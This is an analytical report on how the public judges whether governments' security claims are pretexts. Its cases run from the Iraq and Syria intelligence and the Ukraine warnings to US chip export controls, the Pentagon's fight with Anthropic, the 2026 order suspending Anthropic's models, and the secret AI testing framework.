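Politicians then overstated what the agencies believed. John Chilcot, who led Britain's main inquiry, said in 2016 that Blair's government had presented its judgments "with a certainty that was not justified," as Business Insider's *CHILCOT* reported. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses secret reports for the prime minister, should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Conversation described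 Foreign Office advice from December 2001 that already used more definite language than the JIC's. The committee later failed to ensure that Blair's foreword to the dossier matched the main text.

It is harder to show that the weapons were a pretext. Blair wrote to President George W. Bush in July 2002 that he would be with him "whatever." Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons as the main reason for war because everyone in the government could agree on it. His remark shows that officials had other reasons too, but they may have agreed on weapons because they all believed Iraq had them.

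Much of the British public suspected bad faith. In August 2003, Blair told a judicial inquiry that he would have resigned if his government had exaggerated the case for war. A poll published the next day found that 59% of Britons thought he could not be trusted and 27% thought he could, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Brits don't trust Blair* (2003).

### The Syria vote of August 2013

On August 21, 2013, someone attacked suburbs of Damascus with chemical weapons. Three hospitals received about 3,600 patients within three hours, and at least 350 people died. Eight days later, David Cameron, by then Britain's prime minister, asked the House of Commons to accept that a response to Syrian President Bashar al-Assad's government might require military action.

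This time the government published the Joint Intelligence Committee's own conclusions. In *Syria* (2013), the committee's chairman wrote that Assad's government was "highly likely" to have carried out the attack. It had used chemical weapons on at least 14 earlier occasions, and the opposition could not have mounted an attack on this scale. But the chairman also acknowledged that the committee could not explain why Assad would do this while UN inspectors were in the country, an admission that an official padding a case for war would have been tempted to leave out.

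Hansard's record of the debate, *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), shows how much effort Cameron put into addressing the doubts left by Iraq. He told Parliament that his case did not depend on any particular piece of intelligence and pointed to at least 95 videos of the attack. He also admitted that public opinion had been "well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode." Ed Miliband, the opposition leader, wanted to hear from the UN inspectors first, arguing that "evidence should precede decision." Jack Straw, who had been Blair's foreign secretary, thought Assad's government was probably guilty but recalled that the evidence about Iraq's weapons had also seemed very strong.

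Other MPs rejected the government's word altogether. In *Interpreting the Syria vote*, Strong (2015) quotes one who vowed not to trust "one single solitary assurance" from a prime minister again. The videos and hospital reports showed that a chemical attack had happened, but not who had ordered it, and the UN inspectors had no authority to assign blame. To judge who was responsible, MPs had to rely heavily on the same committee that had been wrong about Iraq. Strong found them especially suspicious of secret intelligence and thought some would believe the opposite of whatever ministers told them based on it. The Iraq mistake could not justify believing the opposite unless ministers were more likely to accuse Assad when he was innocent than when he was guilty.

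The government lost by 285 votes to 272. Miliband's alternative motion, which also lost, left military action open too, so the result was not a clear verdict on the evidence. Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, parliaments, and foreign policy*, point out that the vast majority of MPs voted for one of the two motions. Thirty members of Cameron's own party rebelled, mainly because they doubted that missile strikes would achieve anything, and the party's managers had done little to win over wavering MPs. The government would have won if seven MPs had switched sides, so either distrust left over from Iraq or poor party management could have decided the vote.

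Speakers mentioned Iraq 100 times, according to the Remote Warfare Programme's *Pacifism or Pragmatism?* (2018). Kaarbo and Kenealy caution that it is hard to tell whether an MP who cited Iraq had learned from it or was using it to support an existing view.

### Disbelief and opposition to war

The polls suggest that many people opposed strikes for reasons other than disbelief. In June 2013, YouGov, a British polling company, asked people whom they trusted to investigate the use of chemical weapons in Syria. Only 40% trusted the British government and 46% did not, but 60% thought Assad's troops had probably used such weapons. People can evidently distrust a source and still believe its claim, perhaps because they already think the accused is capable of the crime.

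Just after the Commons vote, YouGov found that 43% held Assad responsible for the August attack and another 43% didn't know. Belief had not necessarily fallen since June, because the earlier question was only about what his troops had "probably" done. YouGov suggested that voters might have viewed military action differently if they had been sure of his guilt.

An American poll suggests how much difference that would have made. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 53% of Americans saw clear evidence that Syria's government had used chemical weapons. Of this group, 41% favored airstrikes and 41% opposed them. Only 29% of the whole sample favored strikes, so support among everyone else was about 15%. People who believed the evidence were therefore much more likely to favor strikes, although some people may have been reluctant to accept the evidence because they opposed strikes. Still, most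 people who accepted the evidence did not favor strikes. A CNN poll reported by UPI (2013) also found that eight in ten Americans believed Assad had used chemical weapons, but most opposed a strike.

Many Americans and Britons expected strikes on Syria to make things worse. Pew Research Center found that 74% of Americans thought airstrikes would probably cause a backlash against the United States and its allies, while only 33% thought they would discourage further chemical attacks. In Britain, 63% told pollsters before the vote that missile strikes would make matters worse, according to Channel 4's *Syria* (2013). British opposition then rose from about half the public in late August to 69% in early September, even though governments had presented more evidence by then (YouGov's *British opposition to Syria intervention hardens* (2013)). This suggests that lack of evidence was not the main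 objection.

The Iraq war gave people a reason to doubt intelligence and showed them that an invasion can lead to years of violence. Grice (2013), in *Syria crisis*, reported that 62% of Britons thought the experience of Iraq meant Britain should keep out of Middle Eastern conflicts for the foreseeable future. The question did not separate doubts about intelligence from concern about the violence that followed the invasion. The war's outcome could still have turned voters against another war even if inspectors had found chemical weapons in Baghdad.

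MPs still approved airstrikes in Iraq in September 2014, against the Islamic State group, which had posted videos of its members beheading captives. Strong observes that ministers did not need secret intelligence to make that case, and 57% of the public supported joining the strikes. The contrast suggests that the Iraq War had mainly damaged trust in claims that people could not check for themselves, though this time the Iraqi government had also asked for help.

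In September 2013, Syria admitted that it had chemical weapons and agreed to give them up, and the United States and Russia settled the terms. Days later, UN inspectors confirmed that the attackers had used the nerve agent sarin on a large scale.

### The warnings about Ukraine

In late 2021, as Russian forces gathered around Ukraine, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that President Vladimir Putin was planning a full invasion. The two governments warned their allies in private and also published an unusual amount of their intelligence. Zegart, an American scholar of intelligence, wrote that the US government had never revealed so much "in such detail, so fast."

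| Public warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 3, 2021: US officials say Russia is planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps as soon as early 2022 | Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, with a force of roughly that size |
| January 22: Britain says Moscow is considering Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian lawmaker, to lead a government in Kyiv | Nobody could test this, because Russia failed to take Kyiv |
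| February 3: US officials say Russia has planned a film of a fake Ukrainian attack, using corpses and actors | No such film appeared, though pro-Russian groups circulated cruder staged footage |
| February 17: The US secretary of state tells the UN that Russia will invent a pretext, then attack with missiles, bombs and ground troops | The invasion a week later closely matched this |
| February 18: President Biden says Putin has decided to attack within days and will target Kyiv | Russia attacked six days later and advanced on Kyiv |

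Some of these warnings were riskier for the officials than others. On February 11, the US national security adviser said only that an invasion could begin before the Winter Olympics ended on February 20. If no invasion had begun that month, he would not have been proved wrong, but Biden would have been badly embarrassed. The Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva recalled that the claim about Murayev sounded absurd to many people because he was a political nobody.

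Officials also exposed suspected Russian pretexts in advance, which War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and War* calls a "prebuttal." If Russia had then released a fake film, viewers would already have had a reason to doubt it. But when no film appears, the public can't tell whether the warning stopped Russia from releasing one or Russia never planned to.

Officials mostly released their conclusions and kept the underlying intelligence secret. When the State Department described the film plot, a reporter demanded proof and brought up Iraq's missing weapons. Two weeks later, Secretary of State Antony Blinken brought up Iraq himself at the UN Security Council, where Powell had spoken in 2003. He said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, so the warning, unlike the Iraq claims, was not an argument for an American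 invasion.

### Who doubted them, and why

Many European governments did not believe the warnings. A Guardian investigation based on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026), found that other countries' intelligence services had doubted accurate American and British information. Nasha Niva reported that in February the French president and the German chancellor still thought they could dissuade Putin, and that both flew to Moscow to try.

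In *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine*, Bayoumi blames the deception over Iraq for the disbelief that met US warnings about Ukraine. Blinken's mention of Iraq at the UN suggests that people had it in mind. France and Germany doubted the warnings, and both had opposed the Iraq war, which fits this explanation. But Ukraine had sent troops to Iraq, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy doubted the warnings too. He had not packed an emergency suitcase when the invasion began. He also had a reason to sound calmer than he was, because talk of war was driving money out of the country.

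People could doubt the warnings without distrusting the Americans. According to NDTV, many European officials thought a war on this scale was no longer possible on their continent. The head of France's armed forces told Le Monde in March 2022 that his country's intelligence services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. The French could see the troops as well as the Americans could, but drew a different conclusion about what Putin would do with them. Some MPs reasoned the same way in 2013 when they asked why Assad would use poison gas with UN inspectors nearby. In both cases, listeners rejected a claim partly because the act seemed irrational, and they would have had that reason even without the Iraq war.

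### Declassification as a way to regain trust

Intelligence scholars have credited the Ukraine disclosures with restoring reputations that Iraq had tarnished. But publishing intelligence can't be enough to earn trust, because Blair's government had also published an intelligence dossier in 2002. *Weaponising the truth*, from the British Army's research center, CHACR, says the dossier "casts a long shadow even today."

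The warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine were much easier to check than the claims about Iraq's weapons. Commercial satellite photographs showed the Russian forces, and people would soon know whether Russia had invaded. In early 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq had found no weapons stockpiles, and American officials treated this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. A search can't prove officials wrong if they count both finding weapons and not finding them as support for their claim.

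Specific predictions that come true can restore trust that vague warnings can't. Suppose that after Iraq, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an agency is honest and well informed. Such an agency would correctly predict the week and target of an attack 80% of the time, while a bluffer would do so 5% of the time. If the forecast comes true, her confidence should rise to 64%. If it fails, her confidence should fall to 2%, so a bluffer has good reason to avoid naming a date. A general warning that Russia was dangerous would have left her confidence at 10%, because a bluffer could just as easily have given it.

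These numbers are based on the assumption that the warning does not affect the event. If publicity had persuaded Putin to call off the invasion, the warning would have looked like a false alarm even though this was the best possible result. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* lists deterrence among the purposes of such disclosures. The warnings now look so good partly because deterrence failed.

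How far the public's trust recovered is less certain. Intelligence officials have an interest in describing the episode as a success, and a poll would have to compare the same people's trust before and after Russia's invasion to show a change. American officials had also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days, and the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted that his officers had underestimated Ukraine's defenses.

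Nobody can test most warnings of catastrophic AI risk within weeks, but a scientist who gives one could also make narrower predictions, such as that the next generation of models will be able to break into a certain kind of computer system without human help. Outsiders could check that prediction within months if the testers disclose their results. A correct prediction would show that the scientist understands what AI systems can do, but she could still be wrong about whether people will lose control of them. American agencies similarly foresaw the invasion of Ukraine but misjudged how it would go.

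## US government restrictions on AI chips and models

Unlike the warnings about Ukraine, American officials' security reasons for restricting AI chips and models in 2025 and 2026 were hard to check, because the officials kept most of their evidence secret. Critics also had specific grounds for suspecting a pretext, because officials agreed to relax one restriction in return for money and imposed others on a company that had defied the Pentagon.

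### The case for controlling chips

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, which mostly come from the American company Nvidia. In October 2022, the Biden administration used export controls to stop China from buying the best ones. Officials argued that the chips could help China's armed forces design weapons, analyze intelligence and carry out cyberattacks.

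Chips are easier to control than models because a smuggler has to move every chip physically, while a spy who steals a model can copy it for almost nothing. Chinese factories also could not make equally good chips in large numbers. Still, Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to improve.

The usual argument for chip controls is about who has the most powerful AI, not what AI might do on its own. Someone can therefore support the controls without believing in catastrophic AI risk.

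The Trump administration was less committed to these controls than its predecessor. In May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to control exports of advanced chips to most of the world, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation," as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports. It promised a replacement but did not specify its form, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. But it kept the controls on China and at first tightened them.

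### Licenses in return for revenue

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. They reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over China's rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China, after Trump, by his own account to reporters, first asked for 20%.

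That December, Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip several times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network smuggling H200s and similar chips to China. The prosecutors called the chips integral to modern military applications.

Critics pointed out that a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to a Chinese weapons designer. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said that putting a price on security concerns showed they were negotiable. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that the government would now have an incentive to approve sales that improved China's AI. Critics also raised legal objections, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

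Officials had an argument for the sales that did not depend on the money. If Chinese developers build their systems around American chips, they will keep depending on American suppliers, and Huawei will earn less to spend on its own chips. An official could sincerely believe that this outweighed the military risk and treat the payment as a bonus. The deals are therefore weak evidence that officials had invented the danger, and much better evidence that the president saw the controls as something to bargain with, as he had in Huawei's case.

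Enforcement also slowed. By July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025. S&P Global (2026), citing a Washington think tank, reported that this was the longest gap since 2008. At the time, the bureau was asking Congress for 147% more enforcement money.

In the chip dispute, the critics thought the danger was real and that the government had sold an exception to the restrictions. Anyone they persuaded would have become more suspicious of officials who called a sale safe. That suspicion could easily make a person more worried about Chinese AI, whereas the erosion argument predicts they would become less worried.

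### What voters said about chip sales

Two polls in 2026 found strong support for restricting chip sales. The conservative think tank American Compass (2026) commissioned one from YouGov. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports the other.

| | American Compass | AI Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor's view** | Wants a complete ban on selling China advanced AI chips | Its director praised voters' support for "smart export controls" |
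| **Sample** | 1,000 people representing registered voters, May 1–5 | 1,023 likely voters, June 18 |
| **Choice** | Sell China the most advanced chips, only less advanced ones, or none | Restrict advanced chip sales when national security requires it, or maximize exports |
| **Result** | None 58%, less advanced only 33%, most advanced 9% | Restrict 64%, maximize exports 25% |

The wording of the AI Policy Institute's poll made restrictions easy to support. Respondents could agree that the government should restrict sales "when national security requires it" without believing that security required it in any actual case. The institute also found that 60% to 66% of respondents supported each of three bills to tighten the controls, while no more than 15% opposed any of them.

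American Compass gave its respondents an argument for each side. The argument for a ban was that the United States should keep the biggest possible lead, and that China would never let an American company control its market anyway. That argument did not mention weapons or spying. Half of Democrats and two thirds of Republicans chose a complete ban.

YouGov then asked people who opposed at least some sales which argument they found most compelling. Of those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Another 18% chose the argument that China would steal the technology and push American companies out, and 17% chose the need to win the AI race. Many supporters of a ban therefore accepted some version of the claim that AI is dangerous, but about a third were most persuaded by commercial or competitive arguments.

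Both polls came after the revenue-share deals, so the deals had not destroyed support for restricting chips. The deals may have reduced it, but neither sponsor compared its results with an earlier poll that used the same questions. Neither sponsor told respondents about the payments or asked why they thought the government had allowed the sales. In the American Compass poll, 66% also wanted Trump to seek a deal with China that would increase economic cooperation, which suggests that many voters see no conflict between trading more with China and withholding chips.

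### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models for national security work but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on an appeals court's account.

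The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The label usually applies to a supplier that might tamper with equipment, such as a foreign company influenced by a hostile state. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, yet he expected the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) pointed out this tension.

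A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, set out the security reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards or the model itself, and that one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch."

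An army has reason to worry about a supplier that could withdraw a product in the middle of an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military faces uncertainty if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a critical product. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported the other side's argument that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy Claude.

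That answer is strongest against the boycott. Removing Claude from military computers would remove the danger that Michael described, so that danger does not explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should stop using Claude to write advertisements. The Pentagon may therefore have had a sincere security reason for dropping Claude and a different reason for the boycott.

### What the courts said about the stated reason

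Anthropic challenged the government under two laws in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case under a law that defines supply chain risk narrowly. She temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against it on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record the government had submitted to justify its actions as "slim."

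Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after applying the label, which Lin wrote was not consistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

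A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under a broader 2018 law. In April, it refused to pause the Pentagon's label while the case continued (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). On September 25, it upheld the label by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

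The majority thought that the 2018 law covers a supplier that can limit what its product does, even if the supplier means well. Anthropic trains each version of Claude to behave in certain ways, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority wrote that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for publicly supporting AI regulation.

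The rulings conflict only in part. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and it did not find that Anthropic was planning sabotage. But the judges disagreed about motive, with Lin seeing punishment for criticism and the majority seeing a failed contract negotiation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that under the majority's reading the next supplier would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

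On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thought a rehearing was likely because, since 2018, the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favored presidents.

### How the public saw the dispute

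In a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults, 47% said penalizing Anthropic was government overreach, while 29% said it was necessary for national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, commissioned the poll and published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Among people who knew about the dispute, 50% called the penalty overreach and 35% called it necessary. Among Republicans who knew about it, 44% called the penalty necessary and 39% called it overreach.

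The pollsters interviewed people on February 25, the day after Hegseth gave his ultimatum and two days before he announced the label, so respondents were judging a threatened penalty. Of those respondents, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. The word "overreach" also does not imply a hidden motive, because a person can think that officials sincerely fear for national security and are still going too far.

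The poll that found doubt about the government's action also found concern about AI's dangers. In it, 75% of respondents said AI was not reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and 54% were very concerned about weapons that choose and fire on targets by themselves. Anthropic had given a similar reason for one of its limits. Some respondents may therefore have sided with the company against the Pentagon because they took a warning about AI seriously.

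### The order of June 12, 2026

The government's next move against Anthropic concerned a danger the company had itself publicized. In April, Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. The announcement caused alarm in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models but explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

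A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from Lutnick that barred all foreigners from using Fable 5 or its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, without a license. The ban covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut off both models for everyone.

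Companies call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without writing a public rule. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but had never used one to restrict an AI model's use.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power the department had reportedly never used. The other allows controls when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services will get hold of a product.

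Both grounds depended on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. An American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Still, Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the military-intelligence concern a factual basis.

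Lutnick never published the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited the risk that China, Russia or another country of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The company understood from conversations with officials that they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5's safeguards.

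The order did not go through a review by other departments either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that such letters did not require one. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether the bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to a testing center elsewhere in the department.

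On June 26, Lutnick let some trusted organizations use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on it. He lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

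### Political leverage or a real cyber risk

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out both accounts of the order three days after the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a "highly credible trusted partner", reportedly Amazon, had shown the government how to get past the safeguards. He said the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

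Amazon's reported role makes the warning more credible. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and sold it computing power, so it stood to lose money if the government shut down Anthropic's best models. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, which could benefit from a setback for Anthropic.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It added that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

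Anthropic had a large financial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, since it was losing customers and preparing to go public. Its April warning about Mythos had gone against its commercial interest, because Anthropic held back a product. People who believed that warning should have accepted that the underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands, but they still had no way to tell whether this jailbreak gave Fable 5's users the dangerous abilities.

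The case for political leverage is that the order went to Anthropic while the government was still fighting the company over the supply chain label, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth also celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. But he did not issue it, and he could have welcomed it without having had any part in it.

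Two later events fit a real security concern better than a pretext. As OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was no longer the only target. This evidence is inconclusive because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that carried criminal penalties. The conditions for lifting the controls on Anthropic also concerned security. None that Reuters reported required Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, which would have been the obvious demand if its dispute with Hegseth was behind the order.

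Officials may also have restricted Fable 5 partly to make other companies submit to testing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route laid out in Trump's executive order. If so, the jailbreak was not the officials' only reason, but they would still have been trying to reduce the risk from dangerous models, which is very different from punishing a critic.

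In the same statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law by Congress, and it did not play down AI risk in general. Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay earlier that month. In an AI Policy Institute poll on June 18, while the models were offline, two thirds of voters said that keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries should come before faster innovation. The poll did not ask about the Anthropic order, so it does not show whether the order changed anyone's mind.

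### The secret testing framework

The White House finished its rules for voluntary testing by its August 1 deadline but did not publish them. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose what the rules contained or who had seen them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies the rules would affect therefore knew more about them than the public did, and such arrangements make people suspect regulatory capture.

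According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art." Excluding open models is odd on security grounds, because a developer can shut off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall an open one. The exclusion may reflect the administration's support for American open models or a plan to deal with Chinese ones separately.

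The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary "in name only." After what happened to Fable 5, a company could reasonably fear that refusing a test would lead to an export ban. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public still did not know in October, including which models the rules covered and whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

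The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on September 1. Allen (2026), writing for the group, was strongly suspicious of the government but supported acting on the danger. He wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that advanced models "should be rigorously tested for safety and security," but that an administration that had retaliated against AI companies should not expect blind trust.

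The government released 132 pages of records in mid-September, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. That month, the government also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government nevertheless declined to produce the key documents on October 30. It withheld all 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages and included the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the legal exemptions the government claimed for the framework, which cover classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

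The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact questions in a hacking test could train a model to pass without making it safer. But this doesn't explain why the government would hide its legal authority or the names of the trusted partners, both of which Protect Democracy had requested. Trump made the secrecy harder to defend in September when he called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax, while his own officials were reviewing models because they thought some were dangerous. Those officials could answer that they were worried about hacking, not extinction.

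### How to tell pretext from haste

Many of the facts that made the June order look suspicious would also be true of an honest but rushed decision. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, which left them with an "almost vibes-based system," PYMNTS reported. The original ban on Anthropic's foreign employees looks like the kind of mistake unprepared officials would make. Rozenshtein noted that it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Lutnick partly reversed it two weeks later.

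Suppose an investigator thinks an order is equally likely to be pretextual or hasty. If 90% of both kinds of order skip review by other departments, learning that this one did should leave her confidence in a pretext at 50%. A demand for an unrelated concession would be much more informative. If officials make one in 40% of pretextual cases but only 2% of hasty ones, finding such a demand should raise her confidence to 95%, while finding none after a thorough search should lower it to 38%.

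| Question | Answer that would suggest haste | Answer that would suggest a pretext | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did officials test the jailbreak? | Briefly, before they sent the letter | Only after they had decided to act against Anthropic | Kessler said the government evaluated the risks, but gave no date |
| Did they try it on rival models? | No, but they did so soon afterwards | Yes, and they ignored the same weakness | Anthropic said other models could find the same flaws |
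| What did they ask Anthropic to do first? | Fix the jailbreak, with too little time | Nothing, or something it could not do | Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model |
| What did they want in the negotiations? | Better safeguards and monitoring | Looser military limits or an end to the lawsuits | The reported conditions concern security |

Some of the answers could fit both a real security concern and dislike of the company. Officials might have found a serious jailbreak and then acted quickly because they disliked the company. The best test would be how they treated a friendlier company with an equally serious jailbreak in a model it had already released. The GPT-5.6 case comes close, but OpenAI had not yet released that model to the public.

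Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply chain label forced the Pentagon to show a judge its reasons. A judge may never review the reasons for the June order, because the government can argue that the customer's lawsuit became moot when Lutnick lifted the controls. An inspector general could still collect the test results and internal messages, as the Justice Department's inspector general did after the San Bernardino case.

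## AI companies' warnings and the charge of market protection

In June 2026, Anthropic disputed the government's security reasons for an export order that took its best models offline. Within weeks, critics were disputing Anthropic's own security warnings about Chinese models that compete with its products, and accusing the company of protecting its market. Opponents made the same accusation in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of catastrophe and called for measures to slow China down.

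### The July dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026). Chinese models already made up more than half of American companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

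American officials and companies complained about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were using unauthorized distillation to catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the practice theft and said the government could impose sanctions for it.

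Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubted the claim that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 was only weeks old, and the export order had kept it offline for much of that time. Moonshot could still have used older models, and Anthropic had told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba, another Chinese company, had run the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Even proof of distillation would mainly show that Anthropic had lost something valuable. The distillation would become a security problem if the copy lacked the original's safeguards or helped China's armed forces.

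Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described how government agencies could issue security notices to deter companies from using Chinese models without banning the models. A bank that ignored a notice would have trouble defending itself if the model later leaked customers' data. This method would suit an official with a hidden motive, because an agency can publish a vague warning without having to prove it in court. Will Manidis, an entrepreneur, saw the idea as regulatory capture. Ball said he was predicting the policy, not recommending it. If so, the charge could be a fair criticism of the policy but not of Ball.

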